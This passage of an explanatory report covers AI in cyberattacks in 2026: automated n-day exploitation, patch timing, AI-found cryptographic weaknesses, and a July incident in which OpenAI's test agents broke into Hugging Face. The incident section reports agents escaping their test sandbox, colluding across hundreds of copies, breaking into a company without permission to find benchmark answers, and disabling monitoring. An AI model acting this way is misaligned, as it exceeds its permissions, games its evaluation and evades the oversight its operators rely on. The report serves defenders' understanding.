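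This is better evidence than Anthropic offered in 2025, because Google's investigators had the system's code and data from its victims. But Otto's account doesn't give the number of victims or the success rate, and "no human in the loop" describes only the process from patch to break-in. People built the system and paid for its models, and they probably chose what kind of website to attack, since the victims' data pointed to French sites in media, entertainment and education.

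Whether exploit_agent was the first fully automated attack depends on what counts as one. The agents that attacked 1,200 websites in September also ran unattended, and so did the agent behind the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, an attack no person intended. Unlike those agents, exploit_agent waited for new patches and developed its own attacks from them, so it could keep finding new ways in as long as it had access to models.

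False reports of success were a smaller problem for exploit_agent than for GTG-1002, because the system can test an exploit by running it and checking whether it gives control of the website. This check resembles the reproducible crash that counted as proof in DARPA's 2025 contest. No simple test shows whether a stolen document is valuable, so that judgement is harder to automate. Attackers will therefore probably remove people first from the steps with clear results, and keep them longer for choosing targets and judging what stolen data is worth.

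However, Google found that systems that run exploits to see what happens leave many traces, which for now makes them easier to detect. This agrees with GPT-6 Astra's mediocre score for evasion in Irregular's tests. The traces help defenders only if someone looks at them, and a small French magazine is unlikely to have an analyst on duty at night.

Google did not name a group or a state. It called the operators Russian-speaking because of comments in the code, including an instruction in a settings file to enter the AI models' access keys "right here, not in the chat". The wording suggests that a chatbot may have written the file while helping the operator set up the system. In that case, the Russian shows which language the operator typed in, but not where they lived or whom they worked for. Someone could also have added Russian comments to mislead investigators. The choice of targets and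 the deletion of rivals' webshells look more like crime than espionage, but that is also weak evidence.

No single company can shut such a system down. In 2025 Anthropic could cut off GTG-1002's access to Claude by banning its accounts. But exploit_agent used several frontier models and models running on the attackers' own machines, so a ban by one provider would have left it with the others. Bans are also fairly easy to avoid. In May, Google described services that register accounts automatically and resell access to leading models. A suspected ShinyHunters member used a victim's stolen access key for about three weeks.

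### More zero-days in August

Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026. The average had been 11 a month earlier in the year and eight a month in 2025. If zero-days turned up independently at a steady average of 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would occur about once in 440 months. The rise was probably not just luck, although zero-days do not turn up independently. In late August, for example, attackers used two together against PaperCut print servers.

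Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation. The zero-day counts cannot show this by themselves, because they record that someone exploited a flaw and not how they found it. Several other things could have raised them:

- Investigators may have noticed more attacks. Many companies were searching their software for flaws in 2026, and someone who finds a flaw can check old records for signs that an attacker had already used it.
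- One well-equipped group can use several zero-days in a short time, which would raise the count for a month without any change in what other attackers can do.
- August is a single month, and a change in the trend would need several more like it.

The weights of GLM-5.3 came out only in late August, so that model can't account for most of the month's zero-days, though attackers may have used other models.

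In May, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed a criminal group had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool, though the attacker still needed a valid password. Google had high confidence that a model had helped, because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. The flaw was also of a kind that suits a model better than a fuzzer. A developer had written an exception into the login rules that contradicted their purpose, and a fuzzer wouldn't find it because nothing crashes. Google warned the software's maker and may have prevented a mass attack.

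AI may have had a larger effect on attacks that use n-days, which are vulnerabilities that already have a patch. Because exploit_agent attacked n-days, its attacks would not add to the zero-day count. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) gives Google's totals for all exploited vulnerabilities, which were 127 in the whole of 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026. If these totals include the zero-days, the other exploited vulnerabilities rose from under three a month to between five and seven, a larger proportional increase than for zero-days.

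Google suggests that attackers may find it more efficient to have a model study a patch than search for an unknown flaw. But the n-day figures have some of the same problems as the zero-day counts. Newly disclosed vulnerabilities roughly doubled from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, so attackers had many more to choose from.

### Patching against exploitation

Attackers often exploit a flaw within days of its disclosure. An AI research agent discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. The flaw became public in February 2026, and one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days and five more within seven. For the two PaperCut flaws, security researchers using language models produced working exploits within a day of disclosure. AI also produces many useless exploits. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of the 21 October patches for two flaws in PHP,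 a programming language that many websites use, and most of them did not work.

A simple calculation shows how much this speed matters. Suppose the hospital has a vulnerable program on all 2,000 of its computers, and half of the computers that still need the patch receive it every 30 days. The average computer then waits about 43 days, close to the 39-day average that Ko cites from 2018. The share still unpatched after *t* days is

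0.5^(*t*/30).

An exploit that appears on day 14 meets 72% of the computers unpatched, and one that appears on day 1 meets 98%.

Total exposure also depends on how long computers stay unpatched after the exploit appears. It can be measured in computer-days, where one unpatched computer counts as one for each day that an exploit for it exists. If the exploit appears on day *d* and the number of unpatched computers halves every *h* days, the total is

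2,000 × (*h* / ln 2) × 0.5^(*d*/*h*).

| Exposure in computer-days | Exploit on day 14 | Exploit on day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Half patched every 30 days | 62,600 | 84,600 |
| Half patched every 3 days | 340 | 6,900 |

If the hospital halves its number of unpatched computers every 30 days, an exploit that appears on day 1 instead of day 14 raises total exposure by about 35%. An exploit that appeared at the same moment as the patch would raise it by only 38% compared with day 14. Attackers gain fairly little from speed against a slow defender because most of the computers would still be unpatched on day 14. If the hospital instead halves the number every 3 days, exposure to the day-1 exploit falls by about 92%.

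Attackers' speed matters much more against a defender that patches quickly. If a hospital halves its number of unpatched machines every 3 days, an exploit on day 1 causes 20 times as much exposure as one on day 14. AI has therefore taken away much of the safety that well-run organisations used to get from patching within two weeks, though they are still far safer than organisations that take months.

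An attacker may need only one vulnerable computer, so exposure is not the same as the chance of a break-in. Even with fast patching, about 200 of the hospital's computers would still be unpatched after ten days. Attackers can also do a lot before anyone responds. Four days after PaperCut's disclosure, a campaign that probably used AI-written exploits hit hundreds of organisations, and in at least one case the attackers went from their first foothold to control of the whole network's accounts within minutes. The hospital should therefore start by patching the machines that attackers can reach from the internet.

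Fast patching also can't help before a patch exists. While attackers exploit a zero-day, all 2,000 computers are vulnerable, which adds 2,000 computer-days of exposure each day. Three and a half days would add as much exposure as the hospital has in total after a patch is released, if it patches quickly and the exploit appears on day 1.

Some machines also can't be patched quickly. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 hospital machines running the program are scanners, and their manufacturer takes 180 days to approve the patch. If the hospital patches the other machines at the faster rate and the exploit appears on day 1, the scanners account for about a third of the total exposure, although they are only 1% of the machines.

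## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the live systems of the AI hosting company Hugging Face. The agents were trying to pass a test, and nobody had ordered an attack. OpenAI did not realise that they were responsible until a week after the intrusion had ended.

### From a test to a break-in

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark for writing exploits. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI identified two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar size that it never planned to release. The research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, did most of the damage. OpenAI ran both models with reduced safeguards to measure their full ability.

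The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which may be impossible. The agents rarely gave up on these. They escaped their test environment, reached the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions, and searched for them there. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later reviewed the agents' records and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, according to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*.

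| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents under test reach the internet |
| 10 | An agent finds 14 sets of Hugging Face users' credentials that were already public |
| 11 | Agents run their first commands on Hugging Face's live servers |
| 12 | Agents gain administrative access |
| 13 | Hugging Face's records show the agents' last action |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, without knowing who was behind it |
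| 19 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity in its own research network |
| 20 | The two companies work out that they are investigating the same incident |
| 21 | OpenAI publicly admits that its models were responsible |

The agents got in by uploading datasets that exploited two flaws in the software Hugging Face uses to process files. One flaw revealed passwords and other secrets, and the other let the agents run commands. Less than 13 hours after running commands on one machine, they had administrative access across several clusters, which are groups of servers managed together.

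The agents ran code on 41 production workers, the programs that process datasets on Hugging Face's live service. They took full control of at least one server and downloaded four private collections of source code. OpenAI lists one cluster where the agents had administrator control and a second where they could start programs with broad privileges. Hugging Face counted several clusters as controlled, probably because one stolen credential worked in all of them.

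The intrusion went deep but did little damage. According to a Hugging Face summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents read was five datasets that seem to contain solutions to security challenges. Hugging Face found no changes to the models and software it publishes. A criminal with the same access could have stolen far more or held the company to ransom.

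METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents took part in the attack, which looked to Hugging Face like the work of one very persistent intruder. About 95% of the 700 ran the research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are estimates, because the reviewers used AI to help read the records and warned that its judgement was much worse than human researchers'.

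### Detection and investigation

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses a language model to sort through its security records and separate real signs of an intrusion from harmless oddities. In July, this system helped to detect the attack by connecting several weak signals. With narrow tools, a person has to make these connections. How much work the system saves that person depends on how many false alarms it also raises.

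The system then failed to mark the alert as critical, so nobody paged the on-call staff straight away, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. This happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face said it lost valuable time. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day.

Once involved, staff shut down the vulnerable dataset service and cut off the agents' access to the internal network. They also had to find out what the agents had taken, because anyone with a stolen credential could get back in until the company replaced it. The agents had used one stolen key to register outside machines on Hugging Face's private network 181 times.

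The log contained more than 17,000 events. Most were failed attempts, and the few successful ones were hard to pick out. Hugging Face had AI agents read the whole log, build a timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The company reported that this took hours instead of the usual days. A person spending one minute on each event would need more than 280 hours.

The comparison with "days" is Hugging Face's own estimate, but it is plausible because most of the work was reading and sorting. AI analysis of this kind can still be expensive. METR and Redwood Research used about $400,000 of credits from OpenAI on their review, which covered the agents' messages and reasoning as well as their actions. A hospital could not spend that much, but it would only need to know which passwords to change and which machines to rebuild.

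After the attack, Hugging Face fixed both flaws, replaced its credentials and rebuilt the core clusters from scratch. It also gave each cluster a separate credential. AI had shortened the investigation, but the repairs still required a lot of work from the company's staff.

### Safeguards that blocked the defenders

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with leading models hosted by their developers. This required submitting real attack commands and exploit code, and the developers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

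The team switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. The agents had split up and disguised much of the data they stole, so an ordinary search of the logs missed most of the passwords and keys in it. GLM-5.2 helped the investigators decode the data, and they found about four times as many passwords and keys as before. Without the model, Hugging Face might have left many of these in use, unless it had replaced all its passwords and keys as a precaution.

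The safeguards therefore hindered only the defenders. OpenAI had reduced them on the attacking models for the test, but they worked as intended on the models Hugging Face tried. Willison considered the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure. Hugging Face advised other organisations to prepare for an attack by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves, but it did not argue against safeguards on hosted models.

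Loosening safeguards for anyone who claims to be investigating an attack would not work, because attackers can make the same claim. The GTG-1002 operators got Claude's help in 2025 partly by posing as security testers. Providers can avoid this problem by verifying defenders in advance, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders after the attack. If Hugging Face had joined such a programme earlier, it might have been able to use a hosted model for the analysis. But it would then have sent its stolen credentials to an outside firm, and if it had chosen OpenAI, to the firm whose agents had stolen them.

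### No attacker to deter

Defenders usually try to make an attack risky or unprofitable for the attacker, but neither would have helped here. No person had decided to attack Hugging Face, so the threat of prison could not have deterred anyone, and the agents had no use for money. A thief who finds one company well protected can rob another, but these agents were looking for material they expected to find at Hugging Face.

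Such an attack is also harder to predict. A hospital knows that criminals want its patient records and will pay for access to them, but it has no similar way to guess that an AI agent somewhere has been given a task that its data might help to solve. Hugging Face became a target because of an inference the agents made during someone else's test.

The agents' training restrained some of them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that judged the attack unethical and refused to join. One agent hesitated because it had no permission to attack a real company, but carried on after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. METR and Redwood Research concluded that ethical doubts very rarely limited what the agents did. Refusals by some copies also give little protection when hundreds of others continue.

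### Many copies sharing what they found

The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to leave messages for one another. The agent that found the 14 sets of credentials posted them for the others. When another obtained a password from Hugging Face's live systems, agents working on different tasks used it. Some agents looked for flaws, others searched for credentials, and a few assigned work. One agent took over the notes of another that was running out of its computing allowance, then gave 196 assignments to other agents.

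Sharing changes how the stages of an attack compound. Suppose an attack has five steps, and any one agent has a 1% chance of working out each step. The chance that a particular agent works out all five is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. Even 700 agents would almost certainly fail if they worked alone. If they share their results, each step needs only one success among the 700, and the chance of that is

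1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 99.9%.

The chance of completing all five steps is then about 99.6%. The real advantage is smaller, because copies of the same model tend to fail in the same places. Even so, testing one agent at a time can badly underestimate what a group can do.

Skilled people can share discoveries too, but it would be hard to assemble 700 of them for a weekend and harder to have each one read everything the others had learned. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. Blocking one agent achieved little, because others already had its notes and could repeat its work.

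The agents worked together inefficiently. Some flooded a shared channel and ignored requests to pause, which held up the others. A group designed for attack would probably waste less effort, and OpenAI expects criminals and spies to build such groups.

### An operator who did not know

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved, and warned Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion, which is how the two companies discovered the connection.

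OpenAI could have stopped the attack at any time by ending the test. This case is very different from exploit_agent, which no single company could shut down. But a company can use this control to stop an attack only if it knows what its model is doing.

OpenAI had several earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, investigators found that agents had taken control of an internal service. The investigators repaired the service, and the security tests resumed on 7 July, the day before agents reached the internet again. The people handling the July problem did not know what the other team had seen in May.

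OpenAI has since calculated that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, OpenAI already knew what to look for when it ran this check, so the system might do less well with an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour.

### Ordinary failures and OpenAI's lessons

Many security specialists thought the methods were less remarkable than the story. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that the attack was new in its speed and autonomy but used familiar techniques. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told SC Magazine UK that the agents had relied on the "exact same hygiene failures" that human attackers exploit every day.

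Much evidence supports this view. Users had left working credentials on the public internet. Hugging Face had used one powerful credential for several clusters, kept a fixed password in a program's settings, and let the programs that handled strangers' files obtain credentials for its cloud systems. OpenAI's phrase "hardened production environments" therefore overstates how secure these systems were. A skilled person might have found the same route, given enough time.

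Ordinary precautions also stopped some of the attack. Two attempts to enter Hugging Face's main database failed because it accepted connections only from approved network addresses. Existing controls also stopped the agents from getting the company's automated systems to run a change they had made to its code. So the basic measures that security advisers have recommended for years still work against AI agents where organisations have put them in place.

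The ordinary failures explain only part of the event. The agents also found and used zero-days, including some in Hugging Face's systems, which routine patching could not have stopped. Carelessness with passwords let the attack go as far as it did, but does not explain why it began. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers who studied the incident did not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

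OpenAI's own lessons combine the two views. It told organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction or follows one path at a time. It still recommended the old basics, such as giving each account only the access it needs and dividing networks into separate parts. Its main addition was that each important system should have several independent protections, so that an attacker who defeats one still faces the rest.

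The value of layered protections depends on their being independent. If three independent barriers each have a 10% chance of failing, all three fail together only once in 1,000 attacks. If all three depend on the same administrator's password, an attacker who steals it defeats them all, and the chance of failure may be close to 10% again. Hugging Face's shared credential was a weakness of this kind, since it removed the separation between clusters.

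OpenAI also advised organisations to have AI agents attack their systems continuously, because a small change to the settings can open a gap that nobody notices. A large technology company can follow that advice, but a hospital would be safer starting with a copy of its network, because a test that crashes the patient-record system could hurt someone.

OpenAI staff who receive a severe alert about a model must now pause the model's work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also paused part of its training and, in late August, was still holding back its largest planned run of that kind. These measures address the late-June failure better than any new barrier would, because the monitoring worked but people decided to let the test continue.

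### The legal aftermath

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before it knew who was responsible. In August, Schneier asked why the United States was not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. He compared the case to the Morris worm, a graduate student's program that disrupted much of the early internet in 1988. He also thought that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

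A difference in intent weakens the comparison with Robert Morris. He meant his program to enter other people's computers, and the courts found that sufficient to convict him even though he did not mean to cause so much damage. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted its agents to enter Hugging Face's computers. The law was written for people who break in deliberately, so it fits badly when a careless company's software breaks in.

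California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took a different approach and sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public about safety and that its practices are a "public nuisance", a legal term for conduct that endangers or interferes with the community. He wants the court to make OpenAI change those practices and give up any profits from them. This approach does not require him to prove that OpenAI intended the break-in.

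The suit alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public", according to Deccan Chronicle's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The warnings of May, June and July will probably help Bonta's case. He also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring, which casts doubt on one of its main remedies.

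OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to the detailed reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. The reply is partly fair, since models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer. But those incidents don't show that OpenAI took enough care with its own test. If the court treats OpenAI's published reports mainly as evidence against it, other companies may become less willing to disclose such incidents, and defenders would lose some of their best information about how AI agents attack.

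## AI results on cryptography in November 2026

The attacks described so far relied on flaws in particular programs or on carelessly handled passwords. Nearly all of those programs also depend on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. In November 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published weaknesses in some of this mathematics that AI models had helped to find. On 2 December, US officials revealed that AI companies had found other weaknesses, which remain secret.

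None of the published results gives criminals a practical way to read a hospital's e-mail. The results are relevant to general intelligence because similar models also write code, find software vulnerabilities and prove theorems.

### Flaws in programs and flaws in mathematics

RSA, one of the most widely used encryption schemes, relies on the difficulty of working out which two prime numbers were multiplied to produce a given number. Multiplying 61 by 53 to get 3,233 is easy, but finding the two primes from 3,233 takes some searching. Real keys typically use products of more than 600 digits. Scientific American explains that anyone who knows the product can encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the two primes.

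A flaw in the hospital's appointment program affects only that program, and a patch removes it. If someone found a fast way to factor large numbers, every program that uses RSA would become insecure, however carefully it was written. The hospital's website, its remote logins and its bank could all become vulnerable at once.

Patching would also become less secure. Computers check that an update carries its maker's digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key should be able to produce. An attacker who could forge that signature could send the hospital malware disguised as an update.

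In practice, mathematical attacks often weaken a scheme by degrees, so longer keys may stay safe after shorter ones fail.

### One model for software and ciphers

In April, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at exploiting software. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the same model had found two new attacks on cryptography. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other targeted AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, but worked only on a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

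HAWK had been open to public attack since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review, according to qtonicquantum. The model worked for 60 hours at an estimated cost of $100,000 (Willison, 2026). People chose the targets and kept the model from switching to easier ones, but otherwise mainly urged it to keep going. A fuzzer or a vulnerability scanner could not have done this work, because neither can invent a mathematical argument.

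### Google DeepMind and 1024-bit RSA

In September, an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics chips to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit number published as a challenge. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) explains why ordinary computers still cannot feasibly factor 2048-bit keys.

Google DeepMind's AI agents made it cheaper to forge 1024-bit RSA signatures and to factor 1024-bit keys, Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. Keys of this size are now found mainly in old equipment. Kovacs adds that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

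Forging one signature still takes about four billion requests, according to Antipov (2026) in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*. A device that answers 1,000 requests a second would need 46 days to answer them all, which would give its owner plenty of time to notice. A hospital with an old scanner that uses 1024-bit keys should plan to replace the keys, but it has more urgent problems.

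The agents worked with human cryptographers, so the results are good evidence of what experts and agents can do together but weaker evidence of what the agents could do alone.

### The lattice papers

A large enough quantum computer could factor numbers quickly, so it would break RSA at any practical key length. Nobody has built one yet, but the US standards agency NIST has already published replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. The main ones are ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. Both rely on the difficulty of lattice problems.

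A lattice is a regular grid of points. Finding the grid point nearest to a given spot is easy in two dimensions, but nobody knows a fast way to do it in hundreds. A related problem uses equations with small errors. Suppose the secret is *x* = 4 and *y* = 3, and the hospital publishes

3*x* + 5*y* ≈ 28 and 7*x* + 2*y* ≈ 33,

where the exact results would be 27 and 34. Ordinary algebra gives about 3.8 and 3.3, and rounding recovers the secret. With hundreds of unknowns, and with arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, the errors swamp the answer.

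A system with 1,024 unknowns and as many equations has about a million coefficients, so its key is large. Structured lattices derive the coefficients of every equation from one row of 1,024 numbers, shifted along by a fixed rule. This makes the keys smaller and the calculations faster, but the pattern may help an attacker.

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices. One gives a quantum algorithm that exploits the pattern in some structured lattices. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, so it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size *n* but much more slowly than an exponential such as 2ⁿ. For example, the quasi-polynomial function *n*^(log₂ *n*) equals 1,024¹⁰, or about 10³⁰, when *n* = 1,024.

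| Growth in the number of steps | *n* = 1,024 | *n* = 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, *n*³ | 10⁹ | 10¹⁰ |
| Quasi-polynomial, *n* to the power log₂(*n*) | 10³⁰ | 10³⁶ |
| Exponential, 2ⁿ | 10³⁰⁸ | 10⁶¹⁶ |

At a billion steps a second, a machine would need about a second for 10⁹ steps and about 40 trillion years for 10³⁰, so a quasi-polynomial attack can still be far too slow to use. But doubling *n* multiplies the work of that attack by only about two million, while it multiplies the work of an exponential attack by 10³⁰⁸. Larger keys would therefore add much less security than defenders had expected.

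The other three papers strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices, which lack the pattern and need larger keys. Anthropic also found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack on either kind of lattice that works on an ordinary computer. Failed searches are weaker evidence than proofs, because a better model might find an attack.

The papers come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. Claude models had also used Lean to formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a task people had expected to take years, as Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes. This kind of checking is valuable in cryptography because researchers may spend months validating what a model produced in days, according to a prediction by Anthropic reported in Security Affairs' *Claude Mythos Shows AI Can Outpace Human Cryptography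 Research*. But a correct theorem about how the resources an attack needs grow does not show that the attack is practical, as Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) points out.

### Why ML-KEM and ML-DSA stand

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers formed that month, estimated how much computation the new attack would need at the sizes in use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks need much less computation, yet even they are far beyond practical reach.

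The standards use *n* = 256, for which *n* to the power log₂(*n*) is only 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴. The table's figure of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is larger because of factors that the term "quasi-polynomial" leaves out, which raise the exponent on 256 from 8 to 125. One reason the exponent is so large is that it also depends on the rank, the number of structured blocks in the key. The new attack does best when *n* grows, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA gain security by adding blocks and keeping *n* at 256. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's view that the effect on such encryption may depend strongly on whether someone can reduce how much extra rank slows the attack.

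NIST (2026) also remains confident in its post-quantum standards. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises organisations already using the standards to do nothing for now, because they are more likely to expose data through a mistake in a hurried change than by waiting.

The result still weakens the case for structured lattices. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, writes that he had asked years earlier why NIST did not accept larger keys in return for less structure, and never got an answer that fully made sense to him. On the cr.yp.to blog (2026), Daniel J. Bernstein had already warned against relying on ideal lattices, an especially structured kind. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, and it used AI models to optimise the current version for its estimate.

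CIRG recommends continuing the switch to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older schemes with far fewer operations. It also encourages hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, notes that NIST has chosen HQC, which does not use lattices, as a backup for ML-KEM. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thinks there could be no better time for AI to become good at this work, since so many new schemes are still under review.

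### The discoveries that remain secret

On 2 December, three US bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). A separate NSA notice called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws…* (2026). Both statements can be true if an attack is serious but few people know how to carry it out or can afford to.

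Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Neither company named an algorithm.

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects outsiders' main guesses about which cryptosystem is affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure many websites and Bitcoin payments, may be open to an attack that runs on ordinary computers. Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", though cryptographers also use that word for attacks that are not yet practical. The NSA presumably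 does not think RSA has failed altogether, because it suggests 3072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot be upgraded yet.

### Replacing a standard

Mozilla's own engineers can fix a flaw in Firefox and send users the patch in a weekly update, but replacing a cryptographic standard requires many organisations to act in turn. Cryptographers propose schemes and spend years attacking them, and NIST chooses among those that remain unbroken. Other bodies then write the chosen scheme into the rules that browsers and servers follow, and programmers and equipment makers add it to their products. Both ends of a connection must support the new scheme before either can use it.

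An executive order of June 2026 gave US agencies until 2035 to finish switching to post-quantum cryptography. Their most important systems must use it for keys by 2030 and for signatures by 2031. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. The switch takes months even for two wealthy companies that know exactly what the weaknesses are. HAWK's designers were able to withdraw it 17 hours after the attack became public because nobody depended on it yet.

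The hospital would get part of the change through routine updates. ML-KEM already works in most browsers and web servers, according to Ryan, though post-quantum signatures are less common. Equipment such as the scanners is harder to update because its cryptography may be built into the hardware. The hospital can replace that equipment only when the manufacturer offers something new and there is money to buy it.

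New cryptography also cannot protect messages that someone has already recorded. If the hospital sends a patient's genetic test to a laboratory in 2027 and switches in 2031, an attacker who copied the message can still decrypt it once the old scheme fails. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. This is a strong reason to switch quickly, but Soghoian warns that rushing the change without years of testing could take important systems down.

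### Disclosure, and finders who keep quiet

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it in late July. It shared drafts of the lattice papers with cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, two weeks before publishing them. This timing was reasonable because neither attack threatened a system in use.

It was difficult to keep even the existence of a result quiet. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive whom Anthropic had briefed, posted a cryptographic hash of the main paper's title, much as Anthropic had done in April with its unpatched software flaws. Because a title is short and fairly predictable, Michael DeBono could use AI models to guess likely titles until one matched the hash.

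The secret discoveries are harder to handle than ordinary software flaws. A software maker can often patch a flaw within the usual 90 days, but nobody can replace a widely used cryptographic scheme in that time. Publishing the method would give it to attackers years before some organisations had switched. Withholding it leaves defenders unsure which systems to change first and prevents outside experts from checking how serious the discovery is.

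Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request, according to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The agency is also considering security clearances for such work and a "first look" at significant findings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks the government is right to make these decisions. But the NSA both breaks and protects codes, so it would have a reason to delay the repair of a weakness it could use. A government that wanted faster repairs could also give NIST a first look.

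A pause by three American companies does not bind a foreign laboratory or a criminal group with a capable model. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that others could too, especially now that they know such weaknesses exist. The July research cost $100,000, which is little for a spy agency, though the secret discoveries may have cost much more.

Someone who found a weakness and kept quiet would also be hard to detect. Google could study exploit_agent because its operators had left a server exposed, and its attacks left traces on victims' machines. Someone who decrypts a hospital's recorded messages on their own computer leaves no trace on the hospital's machines. A thief who used the same weakness to forge Bitcoin payments would probably reveal it quickly, but a spy could read messages for years. Defenders therefore cannot wait for evidence of an attack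 before they replace a suspect scheme.

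## One central defender or many separate ones

When every organisation has to replace its own cryptography and install its own patches, those with the fewest staff usually finish last. A defensive system that served all of them could make a change everywhere at once, but any mistake it made could also affect them all at once. Deployment is centralised when one system, or a few under common control, defends many organisations, and fragmented when each organisation runs and controls its own.

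Most defence already combines central and separate defenders. A hospital employs its own security staff but buys protective software that one company updates on millions of customers' machines. In 2026 the British and American governments added national programmes, Cyber Shield and GOLD EAGLE, which use AI to coordinate defence. Neither programme is yet a single system that defends many networks.

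### What a shared defender could do better

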